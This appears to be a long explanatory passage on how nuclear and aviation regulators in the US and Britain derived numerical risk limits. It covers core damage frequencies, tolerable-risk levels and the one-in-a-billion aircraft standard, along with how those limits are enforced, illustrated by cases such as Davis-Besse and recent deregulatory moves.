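If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the cancer objective allows an average of one extra death every five years. A 1 percent rule would have allowed two a year. The Commission thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern. But it did not regard 0.1 percent as the point where danger begins, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

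The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Most of the radiation exposure would occur much closer to the plant, so including distant residents lowers the average. The Commission kept the 0.1 percent limit but made the objective stricter by reducing the distance to ten miles.

### How the working figures fit the goals

To check these objectives directly, analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses around each plant, so NRC staff use two substitutes that are easier to calculate. One is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The other is a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000, which covers accidents that release enough radioactive material that it could quickly harm people nearby before they have evacuated.

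The staff used existing risk assessments to find a release frequency, the second figure, that would ensure plants met the prompt-death objective. A plant at the release limit of 1 in 100,000 meets the objective of 5 in 10 million if an average person within a mile has no more than a 5 percent chance of dying promptly when such a release occurs, because 5 in 10 million divided by 1 in 100,000 is 5 percent. The core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 also keeps large releases within the second figure, at no more than one in 100,000 reactor-years, if the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, fails in at most one core damage accident in ten.

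The 1 in 10,000 figure predates this reasoning, however. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the NRC, proposed it in 1980 as a goal for accidents that melt much of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a plant did much better, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, proposed the same figure in 1981. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to occur only once in several decades, which matches 1 in 10,000 if there are perhaps 200 to 300 reactors.

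The Commission also tried a rounder and stricter number. Its 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define a large release. The staff considered defining it as a release that could kill at least one person promptly. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of the plant and the release kills one of them. If the chance of a release is 1 in a million a year, the average person's risk is 1 in a billion a year, 500 times lower than the prompt-death objective allows. In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make the number several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop trying to define the term.

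In 1998 the advisory committee recommended making the core damage figure a fundamental goal, according to NRC (2000). The Commission declined to issue a revised policy in 2001, and the 1986 statement still stands. That statement "was not a regulation", as NRC staff put it, but it influenced later rules and decisions.

### One accident from start to finish

In another invented example, a plant loses the main water supply to its steam generators once every ten years. The Three Mile Island accident also began this way. Two backup pumps should then take over, and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail 1 time in 2,500, a probability of 0.0004.

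But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance crew leaving the valves closed. The chance of losing both pumps is then

0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.0023

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures. Shared causes make the loss of both pumps nearly six times as likely. The analyst can now trace the accident through to its effects on a person living near the plant.

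| Step | Chance | Yearly frequency of reaching this step |
|---|---|---|
| Main water supply fails | 0.1 a year | 1 in 10 |
| Both backup pumps fail | 0.0023 | 2.3 in 10,000 |
| Crew fails to cool the core another way, which damages it | 0.05 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| Containment fails early and releases radioactive material | 0.1 | 1.2 in a million |
| Average person within a mile dies promptly | 0.02 | 2.3 in 100 million |

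This sequence takes up 12 percent of the core damage figure but less than 5 percent of the prompt-death objective. In 1985 the advisory committee supported a principle that no single accident or issue should take up more than about 10 percent of any objective. By that principle, the plant needs a change, perhaps a third pump with its own valves and power supply.

The result also depends heavily on how often the crew fails. If they fail 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 20, all the later frequencies double, and an analyst may have little more than judgement to choose between the two rates.

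### Farmer's curve

British engineers had been working on numerical limits since the 1960s. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority drew a line on a graph to show how often a reactor could be allowed to release a given amount of radioactive iodine. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, give the line's slope as −1.5 when both axes are in powers of ten. A release ten times as large therefore has to be about 32 (10^1.5) times as rare.

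Under Farmer's original slope, frequency falls faster than size grows, so each tenfold increase in size contributes about a third as much expected harm as the one before. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, which makes a release ten times as large ten times as rare, so every tenfold step contributes equally. Over five steps, the total is five times the contribution of the first, compared with about 1.5 times under Farmer's slope. The change gave large accidents a much bigger share of the permitted risk.

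Farmer also proposed a limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year, but his line does not depend on how many people live near a reactor. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any one person from a reactor that stayed within the line, and judged it negligible.

### Sizewell B and the tolerability of risk

The British limits on individual risk came from a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought that judgements of tolerable risk should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to judge. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comments and another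 inquiry.

HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it much as it is. The table shows the resulting limits beside HSE's examples of everyday risks of about the same size.

| Yearly risk of death | Meaning | Who it applies to | Everyday risk of similar size |
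|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest tolerable risk | Workers | Work in high-risk jobs in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Highest tolerable risk | Members of the public | Death in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Highest tolerable risk from a new nuclear station | Members of the public | Work in the safest industries |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable risk | Workers and the public | Gas fire or explosion at home |

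If the risk is above the relevant upper limit, the regulator should refuse the activity. Between the upper limit and 1 in a million, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, taking the cost into account. An operator that reduces a neighbour's risk from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 11,000 now meets the limit for the public but still has to look for further improvements. The exact position of the upper limit therefore matters less than it would if the operator could stop there.

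The US advisory committee had proposed a similar system in 1980, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a duty to keep making improvements that were worth their cost. It suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and $5 million to prevent an early death. The Commission's final policy has neither the upper limit nor a cost figure.

The British limit for a new station is 20 times the American prompt-death figure, but it is the most a regulator should tolerate, whereas the American figure is a goal. Britain's broadly acceptable level is a better comparison. At 1 in a million, it falls between the American figures of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. According to EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, the designers of the UK EPR, a newer type of reactor, also adopted safety objectives corresponding to this level.

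The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that HSE could not estimate the risks of older stations, so it had no figure to compare with its limit of 1 in 10,000.

### What was reasoned and what was chosen

Regulators in both countries had reasons for the rough size of their numbers, but few of those reasons supported an exact value. Others who made similar comparisons arrived at different numbers.

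| Proposal | Limit on a person's yearly risk of death | Limit on accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| US regulatory staff, 1973 | | 1 in a million, for radiation doses above the siting limits |
| Advisory committee, 1976 | | 1 in a million, for harm comparable to a mid-sized airliner crash |
| Atomic Industrial Forum, 1981 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000, for serious core damage |
| Chauncey Starr, Electric Power Research Institute, 1981 | 1 in 10,000 as an upper bound, with a far lower design target | |
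| NRC trial policy, 1983 | 0.1 percent of existing risks | 1 in 10,000, for a large core melt |

Starr's upper bound is 200 times the NRC's figure for prompt death, although Starr also looked at the risks of ordinary life. The reactor company General Atomic offered two possible limits in a single proposal. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, it allowed either 100 eventual cancer deaths or 0.1, depending on how much extra weight society wanted to give nuclear risks.

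Comparing nuclear power with coal also gave a wide range. The advisory committee cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It took the bottom of that range, 10 delayed cancer deaths, as the most a nuclear plant should cause for the same amount of electricity, and proposed a goal of fewer than two. The comparison supports requiring nuclear power to be safer than coal, but it doesn't justify choosing a goal exactly five times lower than the limit.

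In Britain in 1975, Bowen tried to derive a risk limit from the benefits of industry. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, Bowen assumed that society's investment in industry was raising life expectancy by about 0.05 years annually, and calculated that a new facility could add a yearly death risk of about 1 in 100,000 without cancelling out a year's gain. Bowen later said that 1 in 10,000 might be more practical for people living near a large chemical plant.

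Most of these numbers are powers of ten, partly because the estimates behind them are rough. HSE describes a woman's chance of dying from having a child as "of the order of" 1 in 10,000, and says in a footnote that the figure is about 1 in 13,000. A limit of 1 in 13,000 would suggest a precision that the comparison doesn't have. Powers of ten are also easier to agree on, as in Schelling's money puzzle.

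The regulators also considered what plants could achieve. NRC staff compared a few past decisions with the trial goals and found that the goals generally supported them. In 1987 the advisory committee recommended a core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 "for all but a few existing plants", which suggests that most could meet it. In 1990 the Commission noted that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required.

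Company B's figure of 1 in 100,000 has a similar origin. The Electric Power Research Institute and General Electric adopted it as a core damage target for new designs. The institute called it an investment protection goal, since a damaged core can ruin the owner financially even if nobody outside the plant is hurt. The Commission praised the target in 1990 but refused to make it a requirement.

### Have accidents been as rare as predicted?

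When Siu and colleagues wrote, estimates put the average US reactor's risk of core damage at about 5 in 100,000 a year. At that rate, the expected number of core damage accidents in the 3,840 reactor-years they counted was 0.19, and the chance of at least one was 17 percent. One occurred, at Three Mile Island. The observed rate is therefore about five times the predicted rate, but a single accident is too little evidence to show that the prediction was wrong.

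The world's power reactors have run for much longer, about 20,000 reactor-years. Their three best-known core damage accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. A broader count would also include smaller accidents that melted some fuel, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The last two columns show the probability of at least that many accidents if A's or B's number were the true average rate.

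| Accidents included | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Likelihood at 1 in 10,000 | Likelihood at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 2.6 in 10,000 | 32% | 4% |
| World, three best-known | 3 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 32% | 0.1% |
| World, with the four smaller ones | 7 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 0.5% | Almost zero |

The record fits an average of 1 in 10,000 quite well if only the three best-known accidents are counted, but not if the other four are added. Whether to add them depends on what counts as core damage, because the smaller accidents melted only part of the fuel and some of the reactors were early or experimental designs.

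The tsunami at Fukushima led to core damage in three reactors, so an analyst who counts reactors instead of accidents gets five worldwide, or 2.5 in 10,000 reactor-years. Counting reactors matches the unit in which regulators state their limits. But the three reactors failed from a shared cause, like the two pumps with closed valves, so they aren't three independent tests of the prediction.

Some analysts would leave Chernobyl out of the accident count because Western countries did not build reactors of that design. They would then also have to subtract the years that similar Soviet reactors ran without such an accident. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England happened in a reactor that made plutonium for weapons, so anyone who adds it to the count should also add the operating years of other military reactors.

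By any of the worldwide counts, 1 in 100,000 is far too low as an average for all the reactors that have ever run. It could still be right for the newest ones, but it will take a long time to tell from the accident record. Even if their risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, 100 new reactors would have a two in three chance of running for 40 years without core damage, so such a record would be only weak evidence that they met B's limit rather than just A's.

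## How are nuclear risk numbers enforced?

Accidents are too rare to show whether a reactor meets its risk limit, so regulators check equipment, procedures and records. Risk estimates influence how hard they press an operator, but in both the United States and Britain an operator can miss most of the main numerical goals without breaking the law.

### Rules an inspector can check

A company that runs a reactor in the United States must follow the NRC's regulations and the conditions of its licence. The regulations include design rules. For example, the emergency cooling system of an ordinary reactor must be able to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a pipe breaks. The licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run from day to day. If one of two emergency generators fails, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it before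 having to start shutting the reactor down.

The 72-hour limit is a proxy threshold that an inspector can check with a clock, though it is as arbitrary as 1 in 10,000, since 70 or 80 hours would do about as well. A risk estimate of 1.1 in 10,000 is not in itself a violation, but the NRC can fine an operator that ignores the 72-hour limit or order the plant to close, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations.

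### What the four colours mean

When inspectors find that an operator's poor work has left equipment degraded, they estimate how much this raised the core damage frequency above the plant's normal level. The estimated increase determines the finding's colour. The boundaries in the table come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), and the last column describes what usually follows a single finding.

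| Added core damage frequency per year | Colour | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 in a million | Green | The operator fixes the problem and routine inspections continue |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | White | Inspectors return to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Inspectors look more broadly for related weaknesses |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Red | A large team examines how the whole plant is run |

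The NRC also combines the colours of a reactor's findings with those of 17 performance indicators to place the reactor in one of five columns, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. A reactor in the last column is not allowed to run. A single Red finding usually puts a reactor only in the fourth, and such a plant may still have enough safety margin, according to the NRC manual. Like the lower thresholds in the test ban treaty, the colour boundaries therefore mainly trigger closer inspection. Operators still want to avoid crossing them because the colours are public and the NRC charges operators for the extra inspections.

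The colours measure added risk, so they don't cap the total. Suppose A's older plant normally has a core damage frequency of 9 in 100,000 and B's has 1 in 100,000. Both stay Green if they are well run. If the same fault then adds 2 in 100,000 to each, both get a Yellow finding, although A's plant is now above 1 in 10,000 and B's is far below it.

Some boundaries simply reflect how plants were already performing. For indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, the NRC set the line between Green and White so that 95 percent of reactors fell on the better side, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

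### How operators argue over an estimate

Suppose a broken pump raises the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 a year until someone repairs it. The NRC spreads the added risk over a full year, so 30 days without the pump adds 1 in 10,000 × 30/365, or about 8 in a million, which is a White finding. Forty-five days adds about 12 in a million, which is Yellow.

Now suppose the pump passed its last test 90 days before inspectors found it broken, and nobody knows when it failed. Analysts commonly assume that it failed halfway through that period, which gives 45 days of downtime and a Yellow finding. If the operator finds a log showing that the pump ran normally 30 days before inspectors found it broken, the finding becomes White.

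If the preliminary colour is White or worse, the operator can present evidence for such arguments in writing or at a public conference, and it can appeal the final decision. The operator knows the plant better than the NRC does and has little reason to volunteer evidence that would raise the estimate. To limit delays, the NRC aims to finish within 255 days, and it decides on the best information available if the operator doesn't supply anything better in a reasonable time.

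The NRC sometimes changes a finding's colour after hearing from the operator. In 2013 a generator part weighing about 500 tons fell at Arkansas Nuclear One and killed a worker. The NRC's preliminary finding for one of the two reactors was Red, but its final finding was Yellow, after the operator, Entergy, presented its case. Entergy's evidence may well have been good. But the White and Yellow bands each cover a tenfold range, so any estimate in them is within a factor of about three of a boundary. Risk estimates are often at least that uncertain, so almost every operator has grounds to dispute its colour.

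### Asking permission to add risk

Operators also use these numbers to request changes in advance. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes to the terms of a plant's licence, such as testing a valve less often. The guide, which the NRC says it last revised in January 2018, has three bands.

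- If the change adds less than 1 in a million a year to the core damage frequency, the NRC will normally consider it without a calculation of the plant's total.
- If it adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator also has to show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- If it adds more than 1 in 100,000, the NRC will not normally consider it.

The 1 in 10,000 figure has some force here, because the operator of a plant above it can't make some changes that would be allowed at a safer plant. But the guide is not a regulation, and a low number doesn't guarantee approval, because the operator must also preserve safety margins and backup systems. The NRC also treats the boundaries between bands as approximate.

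The NRC has refused requests on this basis. When the power company Duke asked for two more years to comply with a fire safety rule, the agency calculated that the resulting increase in risk would be about four times the largest it accepts for a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the largest it accepts for a plant with high total risk. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a critical paper from a nuclear watchdog group, quotes the refusal. If the NRC was using the bands above, both comparisons imply an increase of about 4 in 100,000.

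### Davis-Besse

A few years after the guide first appeared, the NRC let another operator, FirstEnergy, run its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio with an estimated increase of about the same size. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor's lid. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would pour out. That August the NRC asked operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled Davis-Besse at the end of March 2002.

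Davis-Besse's licence already contained a natural limit of zero leakage through the metal that holds in the reactor's cooling water. NRC staff thought the nozzles were probably leaking, and in November they drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. But nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running, so the staff could not prove that the plant had crossed even this clear limit. The NRC dropped the order in return for a promise to shut down on 16 February.

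The staff had estimated that the nozzles added roughly 5 in 100,000 a year to the core damage frequency, about five times the top of the guide's middle band, but that the seven extra weeks of operation added only about 6 in a million to the chance of an accident. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the yearly estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded what the NRC generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

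In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzles found a hole in the lid about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's water, and it was not designed to do that.

The staff's estimate had covered broken nozzles but not a corroded lid. The NRC later calculated that the chance of core damage over the previous year had been about 6 in 1,000, more than 100 times the earlier figure. That gap is much larger than the differences at issue in disputes over whether a finding is White or Yellow.

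The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. The NRC issued a Red finding in 2003 and a record fine of $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about past inspections. Juries later convicted two of its former engineers. Prosecutors built their case on false statements, which they could prove from documents without showing that the plant had exceeded a risk number.

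The NRC also ordered operators to inspect their reactor lids on a fixed schedule. Inspectors can check whether an operator has kept to a schedule, regardless of the estimated risk.

### What a British court can enforce

For accidents, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the two figures that HSE set for the public. It calls the upper one, 1 in 10,000 a year, the Basic Safety Level, and has long called the lower one, 1 in a million, the Basic Safety Objective. For an accident that kills at least 100 people, the two figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

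The upper level was once called the Basic Safety Limit. According to Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, the regulator changed "Limit" to "Level" when it decided that an operator with an extremely robust case could exceed it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision, keeps this approach. The operator of an existing plant above the level has to show that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further in the short term, and ONR expects a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise ONR considers closing the plant or restricting its work. But inspectors can't demand a particular action based on the framework alone, because, according to the draft, "it has no legal status".

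Courts can enforce the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to a 1992 statement on the ONR website, an operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a £5 million filter would reduce the yearly chance of a £10 billion accident by 1 in 100,000 for 40 years. The expected saving is £100,000 a year, or £4 million in total. The filter costs more than it saves, but not grossly more, so the operator should probably install it. If the filter cost £100 million, the operator could probably refuse. No statute sets the point between those two prices at which the duty ends. In a prosecution, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

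Under this test, an operator can be within the law at a risk of 1 in 5,000 and can break it at 1 in 50,000 by refusing a cheap improvement. ONR uses the risk number mainly to decide where to look.

Courts can also enforce the conditions of a nuclear site licence. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), ONR attaches 36 standard conditions, including a duty to produce an adequate safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 set fixed limits on radiation doses, generally 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. Inspectors can measure or calculate doses far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a rare accident.

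A numerical test also restricts where companies can build reactors. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026), planners divide the land within 30 kilometres of a proposed reactor into rings and slices and give more weight to people who live closer to it. The weighted population must stay below benchmarks equivalent to 5,000 people per square kilometre in every slice and 1,000 in the area as a whole. The benchmarks reflect a judgement about acceptable risk, but planners can use census data to check whether a site meets them.

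### When other operators do the enforcing

Operators also police each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the institute.

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, using a team that includes engineers from other companies, and grades it from 1 to 5. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn them in front of their peers at a closed annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO's criticism of senior management the following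 year helped force out the plant owner's chairman and president.

These penalties work like those in the repeated game between A and B, because each company will need its peers and insurer again next year. INPO judges a plant by how well people run it, so it doesn't need a risk estimate to criticise an operator. It still failed to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. If a company ignores INPO's advice, the NRC can back INPO up.

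International enforcement is weaker. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, governments report to each other every three years and answer questions about their reports, but the convention sets no risk limit and no penalty. In 2015 Switzerland tried to add a requirement that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after Chernobyl, sends peer reviewers to plants, but no international regulator can close a plant that ignores their findings.

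Numerical targets have spread between countries. A group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended core damage targets of 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, and Hungary uses the same figures. Other governments can choose different targets, as the Dutch did.

### Political pressure in the United States

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and faster licensing. It also directed the agency to reconsider two foundations of its radiation rules (Holland & Knight, 2026). The first is the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. The second is the ALARA principle, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. The order described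 both as lacking a sound scientific basis, according to AIP.

The NRC responded in July 2026 by proposing to abolish ALARA but keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. It argues that ALARA can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit. The agency did not abandon the no-threshold model. Devanney's hostile commentary, *Reconsidering LNT*, quotes it as finding "insufficient evidence to refute" the model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC confirmed the science while dropping the protection based on it. However, the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the proposal would raise the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material that plants release into air and water.

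Dropping ALARA could make the remaining limits matter more. American reactor workers receive on average only a few percent of their 50-millisievert yearly limit, partly because operators have had to keep reducing doses below it. Without that duty, an operator could let doses rise. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC expects other standards and industry practice to prevent this, and that operators would need stricter precautions as doses approached the limits. In July the agency expected to finish the new rule within months.

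The NRC has also passed up a chance to make its safety goals binding. Early drafts of Part 53, newer licensing rules meant to suit many types of reactor, included the health objectives from the 1986 policy. In 2024, before the executive order, the commissioners told staff to remove them and let applicants propose their own measures of overall risk. In October 2026 the agency amended Part 53 and the older Part 50 so that applicants can draw on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors. The agency says applicants must still meet every existing safety requirement, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

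Enforcement can weaken even if every number stays the same. FedScoop reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced people, and that the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more jobs. In November the agency published a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which proposed the 1 in 10,000 figure in 1980. The committee would lose its regular reviews of NRC safety research and its right to a response within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). With fewer experts checking its work, the NRC may miss more breaches, which would lower the expected penalty for each.

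### Political pressure in Britain

The British government is also trying to build reactors faster. In November 2025 its Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. One was that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define tolerable risk.

The UK government accepted this in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026). It complained that ONR's guidance set a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. It promised an expert panel on tolerable risk and a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate", but did not change the no-threshold model, the legal dose limits or HSE's original risk framework.

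In July ONR (2026) proposed raising the 0.02 figure to 0.1. It also proposed raising three similar figures, two of them fivefold and one tenfold. The Basic Safety Objectives would become Regulatory Focus Levels, and inspectors would stop asking for improvements once a plant met them. Operators would still have a legal duty to reduce risk further, but ONR would put less pressure on them to do so. The draft keeps the accident levels of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026 and to update the risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

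In Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, ONR's chief executive welcomes the reforms and promises to maintain safety, while the campaign group Stop Sizewell C calls them bad news for safety.

In both countries, the main legal dose limits have so far remained in place, while governments and regulators have loosened guidance and eased the pressure to keep doses below those limits. One possible reason is that a legal limit is harder to change quietly, especially if other countries use a similar one. Another is that the dose limits, like the 150-kiloton limit, are easy to meet, since doses are usually far below them. If doses rise towards the limits once ALARA has gone, operators will have more reason to ask for higher ones.

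## How did aviation arrive at one in a billion, and what holds manufacturers to it?

An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell a new design, whereas a reactor that misses its numerical goals can often keep running. As part of its case, the manufacturer has to show that no catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems is more likely than about one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators in the United States and Europe use the same figure. Like most of the nuclear numbers, it appears only in guidance. The binding rule requires such failures to be "extremely improbable".

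### Where the billion came from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounts their reasoning. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems, such as the electrical supply or the flight controls, caused 10 percent of them. They concluded that systems on the new aircraft should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours.

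The regulators found it impractical to check that total, because engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning situations that one or more failures could cause, such as a total loss of flight control. They divided the total equally among these conditions.

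1 in 1 million × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents per flight-hour | 1 in a million | Accident history, rounded |
| Share due to aircraft systems | 10% | Rough estimate |
| Target for a new design | No worse than the existing rate | Policy choice |
| Catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Assumption |
| Division among the conditions | Equal | Convenience |

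The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives much the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and admits that the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". The accident rate is also open to question. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts it at roughly four per million hours in the 1970s, which would make the target for systems a fourfold improvement. If regulators had started from that rate and required only that safety not get worse, they would have arrived at 4 in a billion. With the original accident rate but 300 failure conditions instead of 100, they would have arrived at 1 in 3 billion.

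Regulators don't treat the limit as exact either. Under FAA guidance, a calculated probability of 3 in a billion can still count as "on the order of" 1 in a billion.

The number has nevertheless stayed the same for half a century. Britain copied it from the Concorde standard into its general rules, the FAA adopted it in 1982, and the American and European authorities aligned their guidance later that decade. The FAA says it has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

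Manufacturers also have a strong reason to want a common standard, because a company that sells in both the US and Europe has to meet both sets of rules. When the FAA proposed new system safety rules in 2022, almost all the organisations that commented asked the agency to match Europe's rules more closely, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). For the regulators, choosing the number was therefore close to a pure coordination problem.

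### From discomfort to catastrophe

The one-in-a-billion limit sits at the end of a scale on which worse failures have to be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | May happen to every aircraft during its life |
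| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely for any one aircraft, but may happen several times across many |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | May happen a few times among all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Not expected to happen to any aircraft of the type |

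The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate the strictest limit with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years. The chance that a single failure condition causes at least one catastrophe in that time is about 10 percent. But as with reactors, a limit on each source of risk doesn't cap the total. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes.

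A separate rule prohibits any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight "regardless of its probability", as the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) put it. A manufacturer therefore can't normally rely on one bolt or sensor to prevent a crash, even if it calculates that the part will fail only once in a trillion hours. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it to happen.

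This rule is a natural limit, because one failure differs in kind from two. An engineer can often check a design against it from a diagram of the system, without estimating probabilities. The rule also protects against mistakes in such estimates, since a part that proves far less reliable than expected still has a backup.

### How a manufacturer makes its case

The manufacturer first lists what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft and rates how severe each failure condition would be. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it then normally uses fault trees, as nuclear analysts do, to work out which combinations of failures could cause them and how often.

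In an invented example, an aircraft crashes if its main and backup control units both fail. The main unit fails once in a million hours. The backup fails once in 100,000 hours, but nobody notices until mechanics test it every 100 hours. Just before a test, the chance that the backup has already failed is 100/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing both units in the next hour is then 1 in a million × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a billion. If mechanics tested the backup only every 1,000 hours, that chance would be ten times higher.

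A different design could reach the same one-in-a-billion figure with a backup that is broken 10 percent of the time and a main unit that fails once in 100 million hours. One flight in ten would then take off with the backup already broken, and a failure of the main unit would cause a disaster. The FAA acknowledged that its regulations didn't prevent it from certifying aircraft with hidden failures of this kind, and closed the gap with a rule that took effect in September 2024.

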